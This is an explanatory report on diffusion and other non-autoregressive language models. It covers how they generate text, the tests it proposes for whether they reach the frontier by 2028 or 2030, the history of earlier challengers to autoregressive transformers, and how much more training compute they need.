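# Non-autoregressive language models: their chance of reaching the frontier, and how much safety research would have to be rebuilt

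## How non-autoregressive language models generate text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and a program generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Nearly every leading model in 2026 is autoregressive, which means it generates text one small piece at a time, from left to right. Non-autoregressive models fill in or revise many positions at once. The main kind today is the diffusion language model, which starts from blanks or random words and refines them over several passes. Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model with open weights, in 2026, and the LLaDA series from the Chinese company Ant Group and several universities reached 100 billion parameters in late 2025. Whether such models can reach the frontier matters for safety as well as speed, because much current safety work depends on reading the reasoning that an autoregressive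 model writes out in order. A model that revises whole passages may not leave the same kind of record.

### Tokens and the autoregressive rule

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Algorithms such as byte-pair encoding build the vocabulary from frequent strings of characters, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word splits into several. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary holds 262,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The tokens are numbered arbitrarily, and *Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two neighbouring entries may have unrelated meanings. It is less obvious how to add noise to text than to an image, because a token can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

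For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, an autoregressive model computes

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Any distribution over texts can be factorized this way, and multiplying the factors gives the exact probability of a text. During training, the network takes a real text and predicts every token from its predecessors in a single pass. But generating $L$ tokens takes $L$ passes, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the model can't revise a token after writing it.

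Storing past computations reduces the work in each of those passes. Most language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, in which each position gathers information from other positions. At each layer, every position produces two vectors, a key (used to decide how relevant the position is) and a value (the information it passes on). In an autoregressive transformer, a causal mask lets each position gather information only from itself and earlier positions. The keys and values of early tokens therefore never change as the text grows, so the server can keep them in memory, in what is called the KV cache. With the cache, each new token requires fresh computation for only one position. Yuan and colleagues note that caching removes the repeated work, but the passes must still happen one after another.

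### The network and the order of generation

People often use the word "transformer" to refer to both a network architecture and left-to-right text generation, but either can occur without the other.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presents a language model with no attention. Its state-space layers carry a running state along the text and update it at each token. The output at any position depends only on the input up to that point, as the equations in *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) show, and the model still predicts the next token, so it is autoregressive without being a transformer. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLaDA, a non-autoregressive transformer. LLaDA is built much like Meta's LLaMA3 8B, but it has no causal mask, so every position can attend to both sides, and it is trained to fill in blanks. Diffusion models can also be built without transformers,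 and ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM* mentions state-space networks as a workable base.

DiffusionGemma most clearly separates the network from the generation procedure, because the same weights can generate text either way. Google DeepMind made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, to denoise text. The fine-tuned weights still load into the original Gemma 4 code and generate one token at a time, with scores between those of the diffusion mode and those of the original model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the base transformer as the same in both models and locates the difference in the loop around it. Safety methods that depend on attention layers are thus more likely to carry over than those that depend on text appearing in order.

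### Masked diffusion, step by step

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. In the masked version the damage consists of blanks. LLaDA's training repeats one exercise across 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Take a clean text $x_0$ and draw a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1. Replace each token, independently and with probability $t$, by a special blank token M. At $t = 0.2$ about a fifth of the text disappears; at $t = 0.8$ only scraps remain. The network takes the damaged text $x_t$ and outputs, for every blank, a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. The loss is

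$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in S}\log\frac{1}{p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)}\right].$$

Here $S$ is the set of blank positions, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, values of $t$ and random choices of blanks, and the factor $1/t$ keeps texts with more blanks from dominating the average. BERT, a 2018 model, also learned by filling in blanks, but the share of blanks was fixed. Varying that share over the whole range teaches the network to work from any amount of context, including none. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the diffusion objective amounts to a weighted average of BERT-style losses.

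The user sets a response length and a number of denoising steps, and the response starts as all blanks. At each step, the network predicts all the blanks at once, and the sampler then turns some of the predictions back into blanks. When the noise level falls from $t$ to $s$, the sampler blanks a fraction $s/t$ of the predictions. Nie and colleagues tried picking these predictions at random and also tried picking the ones with the lowest probability.

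In an invented example, a model answers the question of when a ferry leaves in six tokens, counting each word as one token. The sampler takes three equal steps and uses the low-probability rule. The noise level falls from 1 to 2/3, then 1/3, then 0, so the sampler returns four of six predictions to blank in the first step, two of four in the second, and none in the third.

| Step | Text going in | Predictions for the blanks | Text after the step |
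|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | The, ferry, leaves, at, at, noon | The ferry □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | The ferry □ □ □ □ | leaves, port, at, nine | The ferry leaves □ at □ |
| 3 | The ferry leaves □ at □ | port, noon | The ferry leaves port at noon |

The doubled "at" in the first step does no harm because the sampler discards both copies. The later predictions are better because the model can use more text, including some to the right of the blank. The model produced six tokens in three passes, while an autoregressive model would have needed six passes.

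### Why the loss only bounds the likelihood

An autoregressive model gives the exact probability of a text. A masked diffusion model can generate the same text in many ways, such as filling in "ferry" before "noon" or after it, and the text's exact probability is the sum over all of them. Six tokens filled in one at a time allow 720 orders, and a page of text allows so many that computing the sum is infeasible.

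The training loss avoids the sum by averaging logarithms over routes. The average of several logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the loss can overstate the model's surprise at a text but can't understate it:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_0)\right] \le \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

Suppose a network generates a two-token text, and the sampler chooses which token to fill first by coin toss. The network's predictions multiply to 1/2 if it fills the left token first and to 1/8 if it fills the right one first. The text's true probability is the average of these, 5/16, which is 1.68 bits of surprise. Averaging their logarithms instead gives 2 bits. The gap would close if the predictions agreed in every order, but training doesn't guarantee that. Researchers call the 2-bit figure the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because its negative is a lower bound on log-likelihood.

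Comparing a diffusion model's bound on loss with an autoregressive model's exact loss makes the diffusion model look worse than it is, by an unknown amount. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) observes that perplexities (the usual way to express the loss per token) also aren't comparable across different kinds of diffusion model, because each way of corrupting text induces its own bound. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained for the paper, the one with random-token noise had worse perplexity than the masked and autoregressive models, yet beat both on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after fine-tuning. Estimates of how much extra compute diffusion models need for training call for the same caution if they rest on likelihood alone.

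The bound's second limitation is that it does not measure how filling several blanks in one pass affects the text. In their 2024 derivation, Sahoo and colleagues let the number of steps go to infinity, and in that limit two blanks practically never fill at the same instant. Real samplers fill several per pass because that is what makes them fast.

### When tokens chosen together clash

In the last step of the ferry example the sampler filled "port" and "noon" at the same moment, each from its own distribution. Nothing went wrong, because neither word constrains the other much. Now take two blanks, an adjective and a noun, in a language where half of all such phrases read "red sunset" and the other half "blue moon". A perfect network gives the first blank "red" or "blue" with probability 1/2 each, and the second "sunset" or "moon" with probability 1/2 each. Drawing both at once yields four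 phrases, each a quarter of the time:

- red sunset
- blue moon
- red moon
- blue sunset

Half the output is phrases nobody writes, even though the prediction for each individual token was exactly right. Filling in the adjective first and the noun in the next pass eliminates the problem.

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "New City", which combines New York and Mexico City. In *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a prompt offers a choice between Harry Potter and Star Wars, and parallel decoding makes "Harry Wars" the most likely answer. This can happen because a real network's predictions are slightly inconsistent. Exact predictions would give "Harry" and "Potter" equal probability, so "Harry Wars" could at best tie for most likely.

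Kang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the damage. It uses the total correlation of the tokens filled together, which is the sum of their separate entropies (uncertainties) minus the entropy of the combination. For the sunset and the moon, that is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If a model fills a text in $T$ groups, the distance between its distribution and the real one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at least the total correlation within each group, added up over the $T$ steps. A better network can't lower this bound, because it comes from the data. With the best possible grouping, the bound never rises as $T$ grows, and it reaches zero when each group holds a single token.

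The floor varies enormously with the task. Copying a list has no floor, because the input determines every token. Shuffling a list has a very high one, because each item can go in only one position. Filling even two positions per pass drives an ideal model's accuracy towards zero as the list grows, while filling one per pass gives perfect accuracy. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5 on these list tasks, its accuracy followed the predicted pattern. Ordinary prose and code lie somewhere in between. *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, masked models stay competitive on accuracy only if they fill just a few tokens per pass.

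### Uniform noise, where any token can change

Basic masked diffusion also makes a clash between tokens permanent. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that a token cannot change once it is unmasked. Some samplers mask earlier tokens again when confidence in them is low, but this is a heuristic added to the basic method.

Uniform-noise diffusion corrupts text with wrong tokens in place of blanks. In DiffusionGemma's version a token survives to noise level $t$ with probability $\kappa_t$, and otherwise gives way to a token drawn at random from the vocabulary of size $V$:

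$$P(x_t^i \mid x_0^i) = \kappa_t\,\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = x_0^i] + (1-\kappa_t)\,\frac{1}{V}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the token is still the original one and 0 if it is not. Nothing marks which tokens are noise, so the network has to predict the right token at every position, including positions that are already right, and DiffusionGemma's training loss sums the prediction error over all of them. Generation begins with a stretch of random tokens, any of which may change at any step. In Google DeepMind's illustration, the same two slots start as a random "blue moon", become "dark cloud" a third of the way through and end as "red sunset". If one pass produces "red moon", the next pass takes both words as input and can change either. Kang and colleagues' proof assumes that each token is settled once, so it does not directly apply to this kind of model.

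DiffusionGemma's sampler also tries to prevent clashes, rather than leaving them all to be repaired later. At each step it draws a candidate token for every position and ranks the positions by entropy. It accepts candidates starting from the most certain, until their accumulated entropy passes a budget of 0.1, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. This reduces clashes because a token that is already nearly certain depends little on its neighbours. An adjective split evenly between "red" and "blue" is far over the budget on its own, so the sampler accepts at most one of two such undecided words, and the other waits for a pass in which the model can see the first. Denoising ends when average entropy drops below 0.005 and two successive passes agree on the most likely tokens. It takes about 12 steps on average and is capped at 48. Each step also passes a set of vectors carrying its predictions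 to the next, which matters for whether people can read the model's reasoning.

A model that can revise its earlier choices can also replace correct tokens with wrong ones. *Know When to Hold 'em* (2026) found that uniform-noise models trained only on the likelihood bound fail to keep tokens that were already correct, and that their output becomes less varied when the final steps become greedy. Uniform noise also scores worse on likelihood than masking, even allowing for how loose that comparison is, but it tends to do better when only a few steps are available. Yuan and colleagues find that masking is the dominant approach among large models, though DiffusionGemma is a prominent exception.

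### Block diffusion

Diffusion over a whole response has two practical defects. First, someone must choose the response length in advance. Second, the KV cache stops working. Attention runs in both directions, so filling one blank changes the keys and values at every other position, and each pass must redo the whole computation. Nie and colleagues describe LLaDA as incompatible with KV caching for this reason.

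Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, proposed the compromise that the largest models have since adopted. They cut the text into $B$ blocks and wrote

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p(x^b \mid x^{<b}),$$

where $x^b$ is block $b$ and $x^{<b}$ is everything before it. This is the autoregressive rule with blocks in place of tokens. Inside a block the model uses diffusion. Once a block is finished its tokens are final, its keys and values go into the cache, and the next block begins. The response can run on for as long as it needs to.

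The model is autoregressive when each block is one token long and becomes a pure diffusion model when a single block covers the whole text. The likelihood bound is exact for one-token blocks and loosens as blocks grow. When Arriola and colleagues tested one-token blocks, their model's perplexity on a standard benchmark was 25.56, against 22.88 for an ordinary autoregressive model, though the two objectives are equal on average. The gap arose because random masking hid only half the tokens, so the model had half as much to learn from in each batch. When they masked every token, the perplexity fell to 22.88.

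Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, changed the block size during training. They treated an existing autoregressive model as block diffusion with block size 1 and raised the size through 4, 32 and 64 to 4,096, where each training sequence was a single block. After training at that size for a long time, they reduced it to a small size such as 32 to recover the cache and the speed. The larger of their two models has 100 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens, which Google DeepMind calls canvases. The network first reads the prompt with causal attention and fills the cache, then denoises a canvas with attention in both directions, and finally runs the finished canvas through causal attention to add it to the cache.

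The compromise gives up some of diffusion's advantages. According to *Set Diffusion* (2026), each block must finish before the next can start, the cache can't update until then, and the model can no longer edit at arbitrary positions. DiffusionGemma can't go back to an earlier canvas either. Its longer reasoning therefore runs from left to right in canvases of 256 tokens and is unordered only within each canvas. This makes it closer to an autoregressive model's reasoning than the word "diffusion" suggests. Researchers still build fully bidirectional models, such as the one with 8 billion parameters trained from scratch in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026).

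### Continuous diffusion and other families

The methods described so far corrupt tokens directly. Continuous diffusion instead turns each token into a vector of numbers, adds the same Gaussian noise that image generators use, and converts the denoised vectors back into tokens at the end. This last conversion is the weak point because valid tokens occupy a tiny fraction of the vector space, and vectors that drift into the empty regions between them turn into unrelated words. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026) recounts that many such models appeared in 2022 but almost none after 2023. He suspects this was partly because one of them was measured to be 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive model, though he calls his explanation speculative. He also reports a revival in 2026. Edit-based generators insert and delete tokens, so a text can grow in the middle,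 which is awkward with a fixed row of blanks. Energy-based generators score a whole text with one number. Converting these scores into probabilities would require a sum over every possible text, and finding a text with a good score requires a search.

Discrete diffusion probably leads because developers have to change so little to use it. It minimises prediction error on tokens, as autoregressive training does, and runs on the same transformers, so a developer can convert an existing autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma's conversion took less than a tenth of the tokens used to train Gemma 4.

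## What would count as overtaking, and how earlier challengers fared

Diffusion could enter frontier models in very different ways. One company might run a small diffusion model beside an autoregressive one to make it faster, without changing the text users see. Another might put a block-diffusion model at the top of the rankings. People could describe either event as diffusion overtaking, but only the second would change the order in which a leading system writes out its reasoning. The four outcomes below distinguish these cases, and anyone can test for each on 31 December 2028 and again on 31 December 2030.

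### Four outcomes and their tests

| Outcome | It has happened if, by the date, | Near miss that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| A. Diffusion as an accelerator | a diffusion model drafts text for a model in the top ten, and that model, which is autoregressive, decides which tokens to keep | the drafting model is autoregressive too |
| B. Block diffusion at the frontier | a model in the top three writes block after block and settles the tokens inside each block by diffusion | the model earned its rank while generating one token at a time |
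| C. Whole answers at once | a model in the top three refines answers of 2,000 tokens or more as a single stretch, in no fixed order | the model works through shorter blocks |
| D. A different network | a model in the top three has no layer that attends to individually stored tokens | the network mixes attention with other layers |

Outcome A covers speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. The main model rejects drafts by a rule that gives the finished text the same probabilities as if it had written every token itself. In outcome B, no autoregressive model checks the tokens inside a block. Outcome A uses the top ten because companies rarely describe how they serve their models, and a list of three would give too few chances to find out.

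The near miss under B matters because DiffusionGemma's weights can generate text autoregressively or non-autoregressively, so the test has to apply to the mode that produced the score. The 2,000-token threshold in C, roughly three pages, is arbitrary. It is far above DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvas, and written reasoning counts as part of the answer. "By the date" means at any time up to that date, so the probability of an outcome by 2030 can't be lower than its probability by 2028.

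The ranking is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Raschka notes that each of the four categories makes up a quarter of the total. The firm often revises the index, which shifts the scores. VentureBeat reported that the best models fell from 73 points to 50 or below when version 4.0 came out, and in August Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first on version 4.1.1 with 63. The tests therefore use rank on the current version, and they count a model once even if the index lists it at several reasoning settings. Because the index measures capability, a diffusion model could win a large market for cheap, fast text without satisfying B.

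Some developers will not disclose their methods. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, classifies the attention design of 59 model releases and marks a design as undisclosed, rather than guessing, where the documentation is too thin. By the same rule, an outcome here counts only if the developer states the method or outsiders can check it, for instance in released weights. Otherwise the question stays open for a year after the date and then settles as "no". This default biases all four answers downward, especially A, because a properly checked draft cannot be detected from the text.

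D concerns the network's architecture, while A, B and C concern how it generates text. If a diffusion transformer took first place, it would satisfy B or C but not D, while an autoregressive Mamba model would satisfy only D. Forecasting questions sometimes conflate the two. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts diffusion language models as meaningfully different from transformers, though most of them are transformers.

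### Non-autoregressive translation

Researchers have tried to replace left-to-right generation before, in machine translation. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) introduced a transformer that produced a whole translated sentence in one pass. Because the model chose all the tokens at once, it could mix parts of different valid translations. For example, "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, but the model could also produce "Danke Dank". To reduce such errors, the researchers had the network first predict how many German words each English word would yield, which gave all positions a common plan. They also trained it on translations by an autoregressive "teacher" model, which are more uniform than human ones. Training on the teacher's translations alone added about 5 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with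 human reference translations.

The model took 39 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 607 milliseconds for its teacher. It scored between 2.7 and 5.8 BLEU points lower, depending on the language pair. It also tended to repeat words.

Two years later, *Mask-Predict* (Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues, 2019) closed most of that gap with a method very close to today's masked diffusion. After each pass, the sampler blanks out the least confident predictions, and the network predicts them again. LLaDA's sampler can do the same. On English-to-German translation, one pass scored 18.05 BLEU, and about 17% of the tokens were repetitions. Four passes scored 25.94 with 1% repetitions, and ten scored 27.03, compared with 27.74 for a standard transformer of the same size. Translation could run three times as fast with a loss of 2 BLEU points.

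These comparisons flattered the new method, as Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*. They found three faults:

- Earlier papers trained the parallel models on a teacher's output but usually denied the autoregressive baseline the same help.
- They measured speed on one sentence at a time, which leaves most of a graphics chip idle.
- They gave the baseline a wasteful shape. A translation network has an encoder, which reads the source sentence once, and a decoder, which runs again for every word it writes. The usual baseline had six layers in each.

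Kasai and colleagues moved nearly all the layers into the encoder, twelve against one, and kept the model autoregressive. Their results for English to Chinese, with speeds relative to the usual baseline, were:

| Model | BLEU | Speed, one sentence at a time | Speed, largest batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 6 + 6 layers | 35.06 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Mask-Predict, 4 passes | 33.58 | 3.5× | 0.2× |
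| Mask-Predict, 10 passes | 34.24 | 1.5× | 0.1× |
| Autoregressive, 12 + 1 layers | 34.71 | 2.7× | 1.7× |

Mask-Predict with four passes was still the fastest on single sentences, but its quality was more than a point lower. In large batches it ran at a fifth of the baseline's speed, because every pass recomputes the whole sentence and the chip no longer has idle capacity for the extra work. The two kinds of model ran at the same speed at about 50 sentences per batch. On English to Romanian, a parallel model called Imputer beat the reshaped baseline by 0.6 points.

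Helcl, Haddow and Birch (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, compared their own parallel models with a leading autoregressive entry from an annual contest in efficient translation. Translating a million sentences in batches on one GPU took the contest entry 140 seconds and their larger parallel model 782. The parallel model was 2.4 times as fast when translating one sentence at a time, but they noted that single sentences already arrived faster than a person can notice. They saw "no compelling scenario" for deploying such models. Every contest entry had been autoregressive until Helcl entered a parallel system, described in *CUNI Non-Autoregressive System for the WMT 22 Efficient Translation Shared Task* (2022). He presented it as a baseline for others to build on and acknowledged that optimized autoregressive models were both faster and better.

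Qin, Jia and colleagues (2022) combined the methods in another entry that year, *The RoyalFlush System for the WMT 2022 Efficiency Task*. Their system generated every $k$-th token from left to right, then filled all the gaps in one pass. It ran 80% faster than an autoregressive model of the same capacity, with equal quality.

### State-space and linear-attention layers

The other large challenge was to attention. In an ordinary transformer, the KV cache grows with the text. State-space layers, such as Mamba's, and linear attention instead keep a running state of fixed size. Long texts then take much less compute and memory to process, but the model can no longer look up a particular earlier token.

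Developers mostly responded by using both. Tan and colleagues found that none of the 6 releases they classified from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from the next two years and 17 of 27 from 2026. Their count is broad, since it includes models that only alternate short-range with full-range attention. Better evidence comes from their list of eleven leading open-weight models from September 2026. Five combine linear attention with layers that look up stored tokens, and none uses linear attention alone. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model both have three linear-attention layers for each ordinary one. K2-Horizon uses full attention throughout. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went from a linear-attention hybrid back to full attention, and later to a mix of full and sparse attention, which looks up only selected tokens.

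Efficiency is only part of the reason for building hybrids. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models from scratch at three sizes up to a billion parameters, and used a 3-billion-parameter model to check their main conclusions. Their hybrids reached a lower training loss than a standard full-attention model. They attribute this to a minority of attention layers or heads finding relevant tokens across the whole text while the rest filter out noise. If this result holds at larger scale, a pure state-space model has to beat these hybrids, which is harder than beating the original transformer.

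Hybrids also make it hard to define a transformer. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to do most of the mixing between tokens but accepts linear attention, so Kimi K3 qualifies. A rule that accepted only ordinary attention would exclude it, because three quarters of its layers use linear attention. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts a model that is recognizable as a modified transformer, and settles close calls in the transformer's favour. Manifold's *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model* set a deadline of the end of 2025. Traders at one point put the chance at 16%, and one of them asked whether hybrids counted.

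The test for D counts any network with some attention over stored tokens as a transformer. This avoids disputes over proportions, and anyone can check it against a published design. The test is strict, since a network with one attention layer in a hundred would still count as a transformer. Under the looser rule, which counts a network as a transformer only if most of its layers use ordinary attention, several leading open-weight models are already not transformers.

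### The Rush–Frankle wager

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on transformers called "Is Attention All You Need?". According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush bet against it.

With less than a month to go, Frankle is very likely to win. All eleven open-weight models that Tan and colleagues examined keep some attention over stored tokens. It is less clear whether the leading closed models do, because their developers publish little about the networks. Forecasters disagreed more than this evidence would suggest. A similar Metaculus (2024) question with 19 forecasters stood at 98% in November 2025, while Manifold's market stood at 64% in April 2026. The term "Transformer-like" probably explains some of the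 gap. When one trader asked about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, Rush reportedly said they count as long as the experts are transformers. A strict reading of the term could still exclude a model whose layers are mostly linear attention.

Frankle would win his bet with Rush even if DiffusionGemma led every benchmark on New Year's Day, because a diffusion transformer is still a transformer-like model. The result will therefore provide evidence about D but almost none about B or C.

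### The base rate

Non-autoregressive translation, state-space and linear-attention models, and the continuous diffusion models of 2022 have each had several years of serious work, but none displaced the standard autoregressive transformer. Developers added state-space and linear-attention layers to transformers, and work on continuous diffusion nearly stopped before its recent revival. Translation researchers mostly took parallel generation into other areas, and Dieleman counts their work among the forerunners of the first text diffusion models in 2021.

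The transformer displaced recurrent networks after 2017, which shows that a new architecture can take over quickly. But recurrent networks also generated text one token at a time, so the change did not replace left-to-right generation.

Four cases can establish little, as Laplace's rule of succession roughly illustrates. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, it estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds as $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The three failures alone give 1 in 5, and adding the transformer's success raises the estimate to 1 in 3. Neither figure has a deadline, so the chance of displacement by 2028 or 2030 should be lower. The rule also assumes independent trials, but these challengers faced the same incumbent on much the same hardware.

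The translation record is also an imperfect guide to today's models. Kasai and colleagues' remedy moved layers into a separate encoder, but most current language models have a single stack. Helcl and colleagues could dismiss the wait for one sentence, but a model that reasons for thousands of tokens keeps its user waiting much longer. Developers can now also convert a finished autoregressive model to diffusion, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma 4. The finding about batches carries over better, because refining a token several times still takes extra computation when the chip is busy. On this record, absorption is the most likely outcome for diffusion, which favours A over B and B over C, but a single success would change the estimate substantially.

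## What it costs to train a diffusion language model

A diffusion language model needs more training compute than an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Researchers who trained both kinds on fresh text have found gaps of 3 to 32 times, depending on the design and the scoring method. If developers needed that much extra compute at frontier scale, a diffusion model in the top three (outcomes B and C) would be very unlikely. But they may be able to avoid it, because the gap nearly disappears when training repeats the same text many times, and a developer can convert a finished autoregressive model into a diffusion model with a fraction of the compute used to train the original.

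### Comparing models at equal compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A common estimate is $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The same amount of compute can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on little, so a fair comparison requires first finding the best size for each kind of model.

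Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, did this with about 1,700 models. For each kind of model they fixed a budget, trained seven to ten sizes on it, and measured the loss on text that the models had not seen. With $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, their autoregressive models had a loss of 2.878 nats per token at 66 million parameters, 2.837 at 170 million and 2.899 at 629 million. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) They fitted a curve through such points and took its minimum as the best loss the budget can buy. Over five budgets up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the best losses fall close to a power law:

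$$L(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}.$$

For the autoregressive models, $a = 40.95$ and $\alpha = -0.0618$.

The compute multiple compares two kinds of model at equal loss. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs the autoregressive law gives a loss of 2.38. For one block-diffusion design with blocks of 32 tokens, $a = 47.79$ and $\alpha = -0.0624$, which gives 2.70. The autoregressive law reaches 2.70 much earlier, at

$$C = \left(\frac{40.95}{2.70}\right)^{1/0.0618} \approx 1.28 \times 10^{19},$$

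so the diffusion model used 7.8 times as much compute. Its loss is only 14% higher, but the curves are very flat. Doubling the compute lowers the autoregressive loss by just 4%.

### The 16-fold gap

Nie and some of the colleagues who later built LLaDA made the first comparison of this kind in 2024. Their masked diffusion models, which worked on the whole text at once, needed about 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models. That figure became a standard argument against training diffusion models from scratch.

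Sahoo and colleagues reproduced the 16× figure, then lowered it to 14× by dropping the factor $1/t$ from the training loss, which makes training less noisy. Uniform noise needed 23×. Eso-LM, which restricts attention so that the KV cache works again, needed 32×. For continuous diffusion, Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that found 20×.

The gap has plausible explanations. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an autoregressive model is always trained on the same task, while a diffusion model must learn to fill blanks in any order. The autoregressive model also learns from every token of a training text, while the diffusion model learns only from the blanks. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) explains that uniform noise makes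 the task even harder, because the model must also work out which tokens are wrong.

The gap shows up in larger models too. Sahoo and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters each on the same 2.1 trillion tokens, and the autoregressive one scored highest on all six of their likelihood-based tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 72.7% and the best diffusion model scored 53.4%. That diffusion model was the uniform-noise one, which beat the autoregressive model on GSM8K.

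### Scoring the order a model actually uses

Part of the 16× comes from how researchers scored the diffusion models. They used the likelihood bound, which averages over every order in which a model could fill the blanks. Most samplers in use follow a fixed rule, such as filling the most confident position first. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, showed that a fixed rule makes the exact likelihood easy to compute. Their method replays generation on a real text:

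1. The rule picks the next position to fill.
2. The method records the probability that the model gave to the true token there.
3. It reveals the true token and returns to the first step.

Under a fixed rule, only one order can produce a given text, so the product of the recorded probabilities is the text's exact likelihood, with no need to sum over orders.

In the earlier two-token example, the network gives the text probability 1/2 when it fills the left token first and 1/8 when it fills the right one first. The bound on the text's surprise is 2 bits. The exact surprise is 1 bit for a sampler that always starts on the left and 3 bits for one that always starts on the right, so the exact score can be worse than the bound. That happened for a few of Wang and colleagues' full-sequence models, but for every diffusion design they tested, exact scoring gave a smaller compute multiple at $10^{20}$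 FLOPs than the bound did.

Turok and colleagues rescored the models that Nie's team had released, filling in one token at a time from left to right, and the multiple at $10^{20}$ FLOPs fell from 15.9 to 9.4. Wang and colleagues trained their own full-sequence models and got 17.8 by the bound and 12.8 by exact likelihood, filling in the most confident token first. The two exact figures, 9.4 and 12.8, differ partly because Turok and colleagues extended the diffusion curve until it reached the autoregressive loss, while Wang and colleagues looked up the diffusion loss on the autoregressive curve, where they had measurements. Turok and colleagues' method gives 10.5 for Wang and colleagues' models.

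Exact scoring also changes results on multiple-choice tests, which usually take the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. It raised LLaDA's average over six such tests from 54.3% to 58.5%, and the largest gain on a single test was 9.7 points. If Sahoo and colleagues' models gained as much, the scoring method could explain some of their 19-point deficit on ARC-Easy, but probably not most of it.

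Both teams' multiples are for models that fill one token per pass, which gives up the speed that makes diffusion attractive. Filling several tokens at once causes the clashes described earlier, so a diffusion model running at full speed is probably further behind than 12.8×. DUEL also can't score samplers that revisit tokens they have already filled, such as DiffusionGemma's.

### Shorter blocks

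Wang and colleagues then reduced the multiple further by changing the models themselves. Their results at $10^{20}$ FLOPs were:

| Design and scoring | Full sequence | Blocks of 32 | Blocks of 16 | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, bound | 17.8× | 16.5× | 13.6× | 10.1× | 6.3× |
| Single network, exact | 12.8× | 9.6× | 7.8× | 5.9× | 4.1× |
| Encoder and decoder, exact | not applicable | 7.8× | 6.3× | 4.6× | 3.0× |

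Block diffusion produces better models for the same compute budget, even though it allows only about half as many training steps. Each step takes roughly twice the compute because a single network has to process a clean copy of the text alongside the noisy one to learn from all the blocks in one pass. Wang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that some left-to-right order makes language easier to learn. Splitting the network into an encoder that reads the clean text and a decoder that fills in the current block saves compute, because neither copy has to pass through all the layers. The best split gave the decoder between about 64% and 77% of the layers, with more for larger blocks.

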